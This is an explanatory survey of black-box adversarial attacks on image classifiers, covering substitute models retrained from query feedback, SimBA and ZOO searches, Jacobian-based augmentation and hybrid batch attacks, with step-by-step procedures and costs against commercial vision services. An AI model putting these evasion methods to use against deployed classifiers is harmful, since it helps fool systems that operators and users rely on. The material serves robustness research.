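# Refining substitute models with query feedback during black-box attacks

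## What is a substitute model, and why retrain it during an attack?

A substitute model is a classifier that an attacker runs on their own computer to stand in for another classifier, the target model, which they can query but cannot inspect. Many papers call the substitute the surrogate and the target the victim. The attacker studies the substitute to find small changes to an image that will make the target mislabel it. The substitute may be a network that someone else trained and published or one that the attacker trained, but either way it only approximates the target. Each answer the target returns during an attack therefore gives some evidence of where the approximation is wrong, and some attacks use that evidence to retrain the substitute as they proceed. Retraining takes computing time and sometimes extra queries, so it is worthwhile only if the better substitute saves more than that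 over the rest of the attack.

### Adversarial examples

The altered image is called an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits the term to Szegedy and colleagues, who showed that slight changes to an image could fool deep neural networks. The attacker starts from a seed, an unmodified image $x$ to which the target gives the correct label $y$. If $C(x)$ is the label that the target assigns, the attacker wants a new image $x'$ with

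$$C(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \leq \epsilon.$$

The second condition is the perturbation limit, which keeps the new image looking like the old one. The letter $p$ stands for the norm used to measure the distance between them. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) gives L-infinity and L2 as the usual choices. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. A limit of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, lets every value move by about 13 of the usual 255 brightness steps. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) allows an L2 distance of 16.37 on colour images 299 pixels square. Spread evenly, this is about 8 steps per value.

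An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the wrong label has to be one the attacker chose beforehand, which is usually much harder.

Much also depends on what the target returns. Some services give only the predicted label, while others give scores, the probability or confidence for each class. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks, notes that many commercial services return scores for only the top few classes. Scores help because they show whether a change is bringing the image closer to the result the attacker wants, long before the label changes. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) compiled figures for untargeted attacks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Label-only methods averaged between 30,000 and 123,407 queries per image, and score-based methods between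 1,283 and 28,174. Both kinds have improved since, but *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) still describes score-based attacks as typically more efficient and more successful.

### Transfer and search

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute its gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each pixel value, and use it to adjust the pixels towards a wrong answer. Without the target's weights, the attacker has two options.

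One way is to make the image entirely on the substitute and hope that the result, called a transfer example, fools the target too. As *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes the method, the attacker sends the target no queries while making the image, so each try uses only the one query that tests it. Many tries fail, however. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) ran targeted attacks on ImageNet, choosing for each image the label to which the target gave the lowest probability, and only 3.4% of the transfer examples worked. Untargeted attacks succeed more often. A strong transfer method that Yang and colleagues tried on five undefended networks succeeded on between 44% and 69% of images. In *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) attribute the failures to the fact that a pure transfer attack has no way to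 adjust when the substitute's gradient points to a region where the target still answers correctly.

The other way is to search on the target itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimate the target's gradient from its scores with a finite difference:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $f$ is a loss that the attacker calculates from the scores, $e_i$ is a change to the $i$-th pixel value alone, and $h$ is a small step. The attacker nudges each value up and then down and compares the two losses, which takes two queries per value. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. At the $1.50 per thousand images that Guo and colleagues report for Google's vision service in 2019, a single gradient would cost about $800.

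Attacks on large images modify this procedure. Chen and colleagues update a small batch of pixel values at a time, and other methods probe random directions that change all the pixels at once. Trying a random direction takes few queries, but in so many dimensions it gives the attacker very little information about the gradient. The analysis by Cheng and colleagues implies that with $q$ random directions in $D$ dimensions, the squared cosine between the estimated and the true gradient (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none) is roughly $q/D$. For 100 directions on the image above, that is less than 0.0004.

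The search that matters most for later sections of this literature is SimBA, the "simple black-box attack" of Guo and colleagues, because it gives up on estimating the whole gradient and several refinement methods build on it. It works like this:

1. Query the seed and note the target's score for the true class.
2. Pick at random an unused direction from a fixed set. In the plainest version a direction is one colour value of one pixel.
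3. Take a small step in that direction and query the result. If the score for the true class falls, keep the step.
4. If it does not fall, try the opposite step, and keep that one if it lowers the score.
5. If neither step helps, drop the direction. Go on to another until the label changes or the queries run out.

Each update takes between 1.4 and 1.5 queries on average. The directions are at right angles to one another, so steps never cancel out, and after $T$ steps of size $\epsilon$ the L2 distance from the seed is at most $\sqrt{T}\,\epsilon$. For example, 400 steps of size 0.2 move the image by at most 4. Against a ResNet-50 network on 1,000 ImageNet images, SimBA succeeded on 98.6% and needed 1,665 queries on average. That is far fewer than half a million queries for one gradient, but still over a thousand times as many as testing a transfer example takes.

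### The refinement loop

It is natural to try the cheap method first and fall back on the reliable one. A third step then suggests itself, since the search leaves behind hundreds of images together with the target's answers to them. These by-product data cost nothing further in queries, and the attacker can train on them. The full loop runs as follows:

1. Take a seed and make a transfer example on the substitute.
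2. Query the target with it. If it works, go on to the next seed.
3. If it fails, search on with further queries until the attack succeeds or reaches its query limit.
4. Store the images tried and the scores returned, whether or not the search succeeded.
5. Update the substitute on the stored answers and move to the next seed.

The hybrid batch attack of Suya and colleagues applies this loop to a large pool of seeds. The Learnable Black-Box Attack of Yang and colleagues also updates the substitute partway through attacking a single image.

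Transfer examples work when the substitute and the target have similar class boundaries, and the search has just collected the target's answers near one of those boundaries. A substitute tuned on these answers should produce transfer examples that work more often, and the number of queries saved should grow with the number of seeds. But tuning could also spoil what the substitute already did well, because the stored images are mostly slight variations on a few photographs, while its original training data was a broad collection.

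Three uses of a substitute tend to run together in reports of these attacks, and only one of them involves any retraining.

An attacker who starts from a transfer example begins the search at the image that failed to transfer instead of at the seed. The attacker expects that image to be closer to a wrong answer. Starting there does not change the substitute.

In steering, the substitute's gradient guides which directions the search tries. Cheng and colleagues draw random directions that lean towards the substitute's gradient, and lean harder the better it matches the target's, which they use some queries to estimate. Even a poor match helps. By their formula, 50 random directions on a 299 by 299 image help so little that the attacker does best to drop them and follow the substitute's gradient alone once its cosine with the true gradient exceeds about 0.02. In Yang and colleagues' tests against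 the Inception-V3 network, adding this kind of steering to a random-direction search cut the average number of queries from 1,313.5 to 750.8, with a success rate of just under 98% both times. Cheng and colleagues state that they keep the substitute's weights fixed during the attack.

Updating means changing a substitute model's weights in response to what the target returns. In their 2023 survey, Suya and colleagues also treat this separately, placing better starting points and search directions in one class of hybrid attack and using queries to improve the substitute in another.

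This distinction determines which comparisons are informative. Zheng and colleagues find that score-based attacks with a substitute are more query-efficient than those without one, but this doesn't show that updating the substitute helps. If a new method starts from transfer examples, uses the substitute to guide its search and also updates it, then beating plain SimBA is almost no evidence that the updating helps. The fair comparison is with the same attack using a fixed substitute.

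### Counting queries

Even a fair comparison can mislead if it leaves out the failures. Attacks stop at a query limit, often 10,000, and papers differ in what they do with the seeds on which the attack ran out. There are three common averages:

- The mean over successes is the average number of queries on the seeds where the attack worked, with the failures left out.
- The failure-inclusive mean is the average over all seeds, with each failure counted at the full limit.
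- Queries per adversarial example found is the total number of queries, including those wasted on failures, divided by the number of successes.

Suppose we run three attacks on ten seeds each, with a limit of 1,000 queries. Attack A succeeds on four seeds, using 50 queries for each. Attack B succeeds on eight, using 300 for each, and Attack C succeeds on all ten, using 500 for each.

| Attack | Successes | Total queries | Mean over successes | Failure-inclusive mean | Queries per example found |
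|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 10 | 6,200 | **50** | 620 | 1,550 |
| B | 8 of 10 | 4,400 | 300 | **440** | 550 |
| C | 10 of 10 | 5,000 | 500 | 500 | **500** |

A different attack comes out best under each measure. Attack A does very well on the mean over successes because it succeeds only on easy seeds, and this average excludes the 6,000 queries used on its six failures. The failure-inclusive mean is the number of queries an attacker should expect to use for each seed tried. Queries per example found is the total number of queries divided by the number of successes. It suits a batch attack, in which the attacker wants as many adversarial examples as possible from a shared query budget.

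Such reversals happen in published results too. Yang and colleagues tested two searches, an older method called Bandits and a version of SimBA, on a network protected by a filter that removes noise from images. Bandits averaged fewer queries over successful attacks, 759.6 to SimBA's 971.6. But Bandits succeeded on only 20.3% of the images and SimBA on 98.0%. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the averages become 8,124.2 for Bandits and 1,152.2 for SimBA. Yang and colleagues report the mean over successes in their main tables, as earlier papers did. They also report the mean that includes failures in a supplement, reasonably, because an attacker cannot know beforehand which images will fail.

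Even much smaller gaps in success rate can matter when an attack saves only a modest number of queries. With a limit of 10,000 queries, each additional percentage point of failures adds almost 100 queries to the failure-inclusive mean. Two versions of Yang and colleagues' own attack swap rank on the Inception-V4 network when failures are included, although their success rates are 98.7% and 98.4%.

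A mean query count can also hide large differences between images. In Guo and colleagues' untargeted test, SimBA succeeded on half of the images within 944 queries, well below the average of 1,665, because a few difficult images raised the average. An update that helps only with the difficult images could lower the mean considerably without reducing the number of queries a typical image needs.

Query counts also exclude the computation on the attacker's own machine, where the retraining happens. Suya and colleagues make a similar complaint about pure transfer attacks, which researchers usually compare after an equal number of steps on the substitute. When the attacks are given equal time instead, some complete more steps and reach higher success rates. The same problem arises in comparing a tuned substitute with a fixed one, since an attacker with a fixed substitute could spend the training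 time on making better transfer examples.

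## How were substitutes first trained from queries, and at what price?

In the first substitute attacks, the attacker queried the target only to build a training set, and made all these queries before attacking any image. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, set out the procedure that most later work modified. They assumed an attacker who has no large collection of labelled images, knows nothing about the target's design, and sees only the label the target assigns, not the scores.

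### Growing a training set from labels

An attacker cannot query every possible image, so the difficulty lies in picking a few thousand useful ones. Papernot and colleagues first tried picking them with random noise. The resulting substitutes failed to learn, probably because noise does not resemble the images that the target normally receives. Their solution, Jacobian-based augmentation, uses the half-trained substitute to decide what to query next:

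1. Collect a small starting set, for example ten images of each digit from 0 to 9.
2. Choose a type of network that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Query the target for the label of every image that does not have one yet.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on all the labelled images.
5. Make one new image from each image in the set, add the new images to the set, and go back to step 3.

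The Jacobian is the table of rates at which each of the substitute's outputs changes with each pixel value. If $S_\rho$ is the set after $\rho$ rounds, the next set is

$$S_{\rho+1} = \{x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]) : x \in S_\rho\} \cup S_\rho.$$

Here $\tilde{O}(x)$ is the label the target gave $x$, and $J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]$ is the row of the substitute's Jacobian for that label. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount $\lambda$, usually 0.1. The substitute's output changes quickly in these directions, so the target's labels there should help train it more than labels for random variations would. The attacker wants a substitute whose class boundaries lie close to the target's, even if its overall accuracy is rather poor.

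Papernot and colleagues tested this on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers on data its users uploaded. They uploaded MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits, and the service returned a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. When they started the attack with 150 images from the MNIST test set, six rounds produced a substitute with 81.20% accuracy, and the target misclassified 84.24% of the substitute's transfer examples. When they started with 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, the substitute reached only 67.00% accuracy, but the target still misclassified 78.72% of its transfer examples. In these tests, each pixel value could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, six times the 0.05 limit given earlier for photographs.

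A 14-point gap in accuracy thus came with a gap of less than 6 points in attack success. The link was weaker still on a classifier for German traffic signs, where transfer examples from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy worked at least as often as those from substitutes with 71.42%. Running more rounds on MNIST improved transfer by 3% to 9% when the permitted change was 0.3 or less, and slightly worsened it when the change was 0.4 or more. The substitute's accuracy may therefore be a poor measure of whether an update has helped the attacker.

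### Slowing the growth in queries

Each round doubles the set, so $n$ starting images and $\rho$ rounds take $n \cdot 2^\rho$ queries. The 100 trackpad digits required 6,400, and by the same formula the 150 MNIST images required 9,600. Ten rounds from 100 images would take 102,400.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, slowed this growth with reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length. The attacker lets the set double for the first $\sigma$ rounds. After that, each round makes new images from only $\kappa$ randomly drawn members of the set, and the total becomes

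$$n \cdot 2^\sigma + \kappa(\rho - \sigma).$$

With 100 starting images, three doubling rounds and 400 new images in each later round, ten rounds take 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries.

Papernot and colleagues also reversed the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds. They suggest that this helps because repeated steps in one direction push pixel values out of the valid range, where the attacker has to clip them. Judging from the formula, it may also help because a negative step lowers the substitute's output for the label the image already has, and so moves the image towards a class boundary, whereas a positive step raises that output. When the substitute and target were both neural networks, they agreed on 89.28% of test images after nine rounds with sign reversal, compared with 78.01% without it. Adding reservoir sampling lowered agreement to 82.90%, which was still better than the original procedure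 and took far fewer queries.

Papernot and colleagues used both refinements against digit classifiers they had trained through Amazon's and Google's machine learning services. Each substitute was either a neural network or a logistic regression, which is a much simpler model with a single layer of weights. The table gives the share of 10,000 transfer examples that the target misclassified, again with changes of 0.3 per pixel value.

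| Queries for training | Procedure | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Original, 3 rounds | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | Original, 6 rounds | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |
| 2,000 | Both refinements, 6 rounds | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |

The benefit of further training varied widely. Another 5,600 queries added 12.67 percentage points for the neural network against Google's model, but only 0.24 for the logistic regression against Amazon's. Amazon's documentation indicated that its model was also a logistic regression, so that substitute was the right type from the start and more training could improve it only slightly.

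An attacker who trains a substitute on 800 queries and then attacks 10,000 images uses only 0.08 training queries per image, plus one query to test each result. With ten images, training would take 80 queries per image. But the targets were easy, small digit classifiers that the researchers had set up on their own accounts, and the attacks were untargeted.

Chen and colleagues, who developed the ZOO search, gave the original procedure a harder test. They used the same architecture for the substitute as for the target, which should have favoured it, and started from 150 images with five rounds of augmentation. For untargeted attacks, the better of two ways of making transfer examples succeeded on 40.6% of MNIST images and 76.1% of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. ZOO succeeded on all of them. For targeted attacks, the substitute's best success rates were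 26.74% on MNIST and 11.48% on CIFAR-10, while ZOO's were at least 96.8% on both.

The substitute was much faster, however. It took 6.16 minutes to train on MNIST, and the quickest method then made a transfer example in 0.002 seconds. ZOO needed at least 1.38 minutes for every image, and one run of its search could use up to 768,000 queries (3,000 iterations at 256 each). The early substitutes were fast to use but unreliable, and the procedure had no further step when a transfer example failed.

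### Choosing which images to query

Reservoir sampling picks images at random, but some labels improve a substitute far more than others. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack by Active Learning* (Li, Yi and Zhang, 2018) replaced random sampling with active learning, which uses the model being trained to help select the next examples to label.

Li and colleagues made two changes to Papernot's loop. First, they made candidate images with stronger attacks on the substitute, because a fixed step along the gradient may stop short of the substitute's class boundary. These attacks adjust each image until it crosses the boundary. The two best were DeepFool, which estimates the shortest distance to the boundary, and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which solves an optimisation problem for each image.

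The other change is that the attacker queries only ten of the candidates in each round. One selection rule uses entropy, a measure of how undecided the substitute is about an image:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{y} F_y(x) \log F_y(x),$$

where $F_y(x)$ is the probability that the substitute gives to class $y$. An alternative rule uses the margin, the gap between the two highest probabilities, and prefers candidates for which the gap is small. Both favour images near the substitute's class boundaries. The target's label for an image that the substitute already classifies with confidence would usually change little.

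Either rule can pick ten nearly identical images from the same stretch of boundary. To prevent this, Li and colleagues also measured how far each candidate lies from the nearest image already in the training set:

$$d(x) = \min_{x' \in S_\rho} \|x - x'\|.$$

They ranked the candidates by entropy and by distance, highest first, added each candidate's two ranks, and queried the ten candidates with the lowest sums. For example, a candidate ranked 8th for entropy and 12th for distance has a sum of 20, so the attacker prefers it to a less balanced candidate ranked 1st and 40th, which has a sum of 41.

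The experiments started from 100 images, ten per class. The MNIST target was a network with 99.24% accuracy, and the CIFAR-10 target was a ResNet with just over 91%. Li and colleagues counted the queries needed to produce transfer examples that cut the target's accuracy to 10%, the level expected from random guessing with ten classes.

| Procedure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot's, with reservoir sampling | More than 10,000 | More than 25,600 |
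| Selection by entropy | More than 1,600 | More than 5,000 |
| Selection by entropy and distance | 600 | 400 |

This saves at least 94% of the queries on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. Most of the saving comes from the selection rule, because picking ten candidates at random ended up performing about as well as the older procedure. Better candidates helped less. When Li and colleagues queried every candidate on MNIST, DeepFool lowered the target's accuracy to 12.42% after 1,600 queries, compared with 22.53% for single gradient steps, but the two were almost level by 25,600 queries.

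On CIFAR-10, 400 selected queries lowered the target's accuracy to 10%, a surprisingly strong result given that querying every candidate never lowered it below 25.79%, even with 25,600 queries. Selection may not fully explain the difference, because the two procedures also update the substitute on different schedules. At ten queries a round, 400 queries allow 30 updates after the first training, while doubling from 100 to 25,600 queries allows only eight. With more frequent updates, each batch of candidates comes from a more recent substitute. Making the candidates also takes more computing, as the Carlini and Wagner attack ran 100 optimisation steps for each image, while Papernot's method takes one. Li and colleagues focus mainly on reducing queries and do not weigh this extra computing against the reduction.

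A later test on classifiers of brain recordings gave more mixed results. In *Active Learning for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Jiang, Zhang and Wu (2019) built each new query near the substitute's class boundary instead of choosing from a pool. On one dataset, when the substitute and target had the same network design, this lowered the target's accuracy to 54.90%, compared with 62.36% for the Jacobian method with the same number of queries. Against another target, the Jacobian method did better, lowering accuracy to 66.40%, compared with 69.77% for their method.

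### From building a substitute to correcting one

None of these procedures carried over easily to photographs in 1,000 classes. Papernot and colleagues had already observed that larger inputs and more complex targets take more queries, and had started with 500 or 1,000 images for traffic signs where 100 or 150 were enough for digits. Chen and colleagues considered the method impractical against Inception-V3, a large ImageNet network, because the attacker would need a substitute of comparable capacity and an enormous number of augmented images to train it. They did not test this claim, but the arithmetic supports it. Ten photographs for each of 1,000 classes make 10,000 starting images, and six doublings turn them into 640,000 queries. At $1.50 per thousand, that would cost $960, and the substitute would still have been trained only on variations of ten photographs per class.

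Attackers soon found that they did not need to build an ImageNet substitute, because researchers had already published many ImageNet networks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, made adversarial examples that fooled an ensemble of several such networks at once. They then tested the examples on Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose model and training data they did not know and whose labels differed from ImageNet's. Some of the examples worked, including some targeted ones, and making them had taken no queries. But Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reported that only 18% of the targeted examples in that attack transferred.

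Papernot's attacker had to train a substitute on the whole task from the target's labels, so almost any label was useful. An attacker with a pretrained network already has a substitute that recognises most of the classes. Training only needs to teach it where it differs from the target, and there may be little to gain from this.

Attackers also became able to get training data as a by-product of other queries. Papernot's and Li's attackers make queries solely to improve the substitute, and these are worthwhile only if they save at least as many queries on later images. By-product data require no extra queries, but the attacker does not choose them for their training value, and they cluster around a few seeds. Li and colleagues added their distance rule to prevent this kind of clustering. On CIFAR-10, the rule cut the number of queries from more than 5,000 to 400, so by-product data may well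 improve the substitute much less per image than carefully chosen data.

### Dividing a budget without any retraining

An attacker with good pretrained networks can also leave them as they are and spend every query on the attack itself. Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019), in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, studied how best to divide a limited number of queries in this situation. Their work can look like a study of how much to spend on training a substitute and how much on searching, but none of their strategies trains or retrains one. The division is between four methods of attack:

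- Ens makes a transfer example on a fixed ensemble of 10 or 11 published networks. If it fails, the attacker continues changing it and tries again.
- PRISM starts from a photograph that already belongs to the class the attacker wants and moves it step by step towards the seed. The gradient of the same fixed ensemble keeps it in that class.
- PRISM-R works like PRISM but uses a random subset of the ensemble at each step.
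- The query-only method is the earlier search by Ilyas and colleagues. It makes the same journey from one photograph to the other but estimates every gradient from queries, and uses no substitute.

In PRISM, the attacker uses the target's answer to decide whether to accept a step or go back to an earlier image. The answer affects only the image under attack, not the ensemble's weights.

Juuti and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs, with a perturbation limit of 0.05 and target models that returned only the top class and its score. They then combined four methods, using each at the stage where it had been most efficient in these tests. The combined attack uses Ens for the first query, PRISM for queries 2 to 50, PRISM-R for queries 51 to 1,000, and the query-only method for the rest, up to 100,000. Against ResNet-152, it raised the success rate from 91% for the query-only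 method to 100%, and cut the mean number of queries per successful attack from 34,689 to 1,419. Against Inception-V3, the success rate rose from 88% to 94% and the mean fell from 44,158 to 13,477.

Success depended largely on how closely the ensemble resembled the target. The ensemble for ResNet-152 included four smaller networks from the same family, and its first transfer example worked on 58% of the photographs. Only 12% worked against Inception-V3, which had no relatives in the ensemble and takes larger images. Adding networks also helped and required no extra queries. PRISM's success rate against Inception-V3 rose from 2% of photographs with one network to 69% with ten.

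Given these results, tuning the substitute could save few queries against ResNet-152 but considerably more against Inception-V3. If the attacker stops at 1,000 queries and so never uses the query-only method, the attack succeeds against ResNet-152 on 98% of photographs. It takes a mean of 28 queries when it succeeds, or about 47 across all photographs if each failure counts as 1,000. Against Inception-V3, it succeeds on 74% of photographs, and the corresponding means are 107 and about 339.

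Juuti and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service with its own training data and labels, using about 500 queries. They estimated that the earlier attack by Ilyas and colleagues had needed 20,000, based on its roughly 170 gradient estimates, and put the cost at roughly $0.60 instead of $26. The comparison is rough because it relies on that estimate and on a single photograph of two skiers, which the attack had to make the service label as a member of the dog family. Google had also changed its model since the earlier attack, and the older adversarial image no longer fooled it, so the newer attack may have faced a harder target. The saving is too large for these uncertainties to explain, but it comes from using fixed substitutes to guide a search.

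### Pretraining on generated images

Published networks are available for common tasks such as ImageNet, but an attacker may face a target for which nobody has published one. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, therefore build the pretrained substitute themselves, from pictures made by a diffusion model, a type of image generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. The attacker needs to know only the names of the classes:

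1. Ask the generator, Stable Diffusion, for "a photo of a" followed by each class name, until there are 200,000 pictures, and shrink them to the size the target takes.
2. Train a substitute on the pictures, using the class named in each prompt as the label. This takes no queries.
3. Choose an equal number of pictures from each class and query the target once with each.
4. Fine-tune the substitute on the target's answers.
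5. Make transfer examples on the substitute.

When the target returns only a label $y_T$ for picture $\hat{x}$, the fine-tuning minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$L = -\log P_\theta(y_T \mid \hat{x}),$$

where $P_\theta$ is the probability that the substitute with weights $\theta$ gives to that label. The loss is near zero when the substitute confidently agrees with the target and grows as it gives that label less probability. If the target returns scores, the attacker fits the substitute's whole set of probabilities to them instead.

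On CIFAR-10, the substitute reached 80.6% accuracy before any queries. Fine-tuning on 5,000 labels raised this to only 81.51%, against 93.92% for the target. Without pretraining on generated pictures, a substitute trained with 5,000 queries reached 47.9%, so almost all the benefit at this budget came from the pretraining. Shi and colleagues also mention 87% for 5,000 queries, which does not fit their figure of 84.22% for 10,000.

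Queries were far more informative when they returned scores, which also show how close the other classes were. With scores from 5,000 queries, accuracy rose to 88.8%, slightly above the 87.86% that Shi and colleagues obtained from 200,000 labels.

The results that Shi and colleagues advertise with a hundredth of the usual query budget are for the substitute's classification accuracy. To compare adversarial examples, they gave every method 150,000 queries. With each pixel value changed by at most 8/255, their best untargeted attack succeeded on 70.79% of CIFAR-10 images when the target returned labels and 98.68% when it returned scores. The best earlier method succeeded on 55.43% and 56.83%, respectively. The budget works out to 15 queries per image for an attacker with 10,000 images and 1,500 per image for an attacker with 100.

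Higher accuracy again did not reliably mean more successful attacks. During pretraining, the attack success rate rose quickly over the first five passes through the generated pictures and then gradually declined, while accuracy continued to improve. Shi and colleagues recommend stopping early if the substitute is meant for attacks. Fine-tuning on 5,000 answers took them ten minutes on one graphics card, not counting the time to generate 200,000 pictures at 50 steps each.

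## How does a batch attack share what it learns across many images?

An attacker who works through many images can use the target's outputs for one image when attacking the next. Suya and colleagues designed their hybrid batch attack for an attacker who has a large pool of seed images, several substitutes already trained for the same task, and a target that returns full scores. The attacker can use these scores to retrain the substitutes or to decide which seed to attack next. Choosing a good order takes no training, and it avoids most of the queries when the attacker needs only a few successes.

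### The algorithm

The hybrid batch attack extends the refinement loop described earlier. The attacker chooses which seed to attack next and makes each transfer example $x'$ by attacking all the substitutes at once. If $x'$ fails, the query-based search starts from $x'$ instead of the seed $x$. The substitutes' training set initially contains only the seeds and their correct labels. Each search then adds the images it tried and the target's outputs for them.

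The search needs the seed as well as the transfer example, because the perturbation limit applies to the distance from the seed. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and a pixel's value is 0.40 in the seed and 0.45 in the transfer example. The search may lower that value as far as 0.35 but may not raise it. If the attacker measured from the transfer example instead, the value could reach 0.50, a change of 0.10 from the seed and twice the limit.

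Only the choice of seed and the retraining connect one image to another. The other steps would be the same for an attacker with a single image. Suya and colleagues could therefore test these two steps separately, by taking the seeds in random order or by leaving the substitutes fixed.

### Three hypotheses, and the one they dropped

Networks trained for the same task tend to have similar class boundaries. Suya and colleagues drew three hypotheses from this, one for each use of a substitute described earlier: failed transfer examples are better starting points than seeds, answers from searches can be used to tune the substitutes, and the substitutes' gradients can steer the search.

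Suya and colleagues built the algorithm on starting points and tuning, and dropped steering by the substitutes' gradients after a preliminary test. They attacked substitutes for MNIST and CIFAR-10, stored the intermediate images, and compared the substitutes' gradients with the target's. The gradients were almost at right angles, with a cosine close to zero. Liu and colleagues had reported the same for ImageNet networks. Suya and colleagues concluded that simply combining the gradients would not work, but left open whether a more sophisticated method might.

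A substitute's gradient can help even when its cosine with the target's gradient is close to zero, because random directions usually match the target's gradient even less well. By the $q/D$ rule given earlier, one with a cosine of 0.05 is as useful as about 670 random directions on a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels. The same cosine is only as useful as about eight random directions on CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 values per image, and two on MNIST, which has 784. Suya and colleagues made their own measurements on these smaller images, where a weak match helps least.

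Cheng and colleagues steered the search successfully by biasing its random directions towards the substitute's gradient. This cut the mean number of queries per successful attack from 749 to 331 on VGG-16 and from 673 to 265 on ResNet-50, with success rates of at least 99.6% throughout. The weight given to the substitute's gradient made a large difference. On Inception-v3, attacks took 1,309 queries with unguided random directions, 1,119 with a fixed weight of 0.5, and 745 with a weight adjusted during the attack. A fixed weight does poorly partly because the substitute's gradient is closest to the target's at the start of an attack and becomes less useful later.

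Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, follow the substitute's gradient more directly. Their attacker takes a step along the gradient and keeps it if the target's scores improve, much as in SimBA. If neither that step nor its opposite helps, the attacker tries gradients of random mixtures of the substitute's class scores until one works, then returns to the ordinary gradient. With a single ResNet-152 as the substitute, the median attack on VGG-16 took 6 queries and 99.90% of attacks succeeded, compared with 58.55% without the random mixtures. In a related attack that uses only the random mixtures, raising the step size from 0.2 to 2 cut the median number of queries from 117 to 15.

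Those results are all for untargeted attacks, and Suya and colleagues especially doubted that gradients would help in targeted ones. When Lord and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, their method still considerably outperformed the related attack. But both methods use substitute gradients, so the comparison does not show how much guiding the search with gradients improves on an unguided search.

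Results have been more mixed for targets that return only a label. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) tried three ways of guiding the search against such targets, and the substitute's gradient helped least, probably because the substitute was too weak. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the gradients of one or more substitutes alongside random directions and weighted each by how well it matched the target. It reports better query efficiency than 11 earlier methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

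### Starting from a failed transfer example

Suya and colleagues tested the effect of starting from transfer examples by attacking the same seeds with and without them, keeping the substitutes fixed. They used 1,000 seeds each for MNIST and CIFAR-10 (100 per class) and 100 for ImageNet. The attacks targeted the least likely label, which should be the hardest to reach. They could change each pixel value by at most 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

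They ran the test with two search methods, NES and AutoZOOM. NES, by Ilyas and colleagues, estimates gradients from random directions. AutoZOOM builds on ZOO but needs only two queries to estimate a gradient, where ZOO needs two for every pixel value. They generated the transfer examples with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps along the substitutes' gradient while staying within the perturbation limit.

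Attacking several substitutes at once produced transfer examples that worked much more often. On MNIST, targeted examples from the best single substitute worked 35% of the time, while those from three substitutes together worked over 60% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the success rate rose from 53% to over 63%, even though the three substitutes were simple networks and the target was a much deeper DenseNet. Using several substitutes instead of one also reduced the number of queries by an average of 53% on MNIST and 45% on CIFAR-10.

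The table gives queries per adversarial example found.

| Target | Search | Success from seed | Success from transfer example | Queries from seed | Queries from transfer example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AutoZOOM | 91.3% | 98.9% | 1,610 | 282 |
| MNIST | NES | 77.5% | 89.2% | 3,284 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoZOOM | 92.9% | 98.2% | 1,203 | 276 |
| CIFAR-10 | NES | 98.8% | 99.8% | 1,091 | 340 |
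| ImageNet | AutoZOOM | 95.4% | 98.0% | 44,354 | 30,089 |
| ImageNet | NES | 100% | 100% | 18,797 | 14,430 |

The hybrid attack uses 23% to 82% fewer queries and its success rate never falls, so the saving does not come from giving up on hard seeds. Suya and colleagues report an ImageNet query limit of 10,000 per seed, but AutoZOOM averaged 42,310 queries per seed when it started from the seeds, so the actual limit must have been higher.

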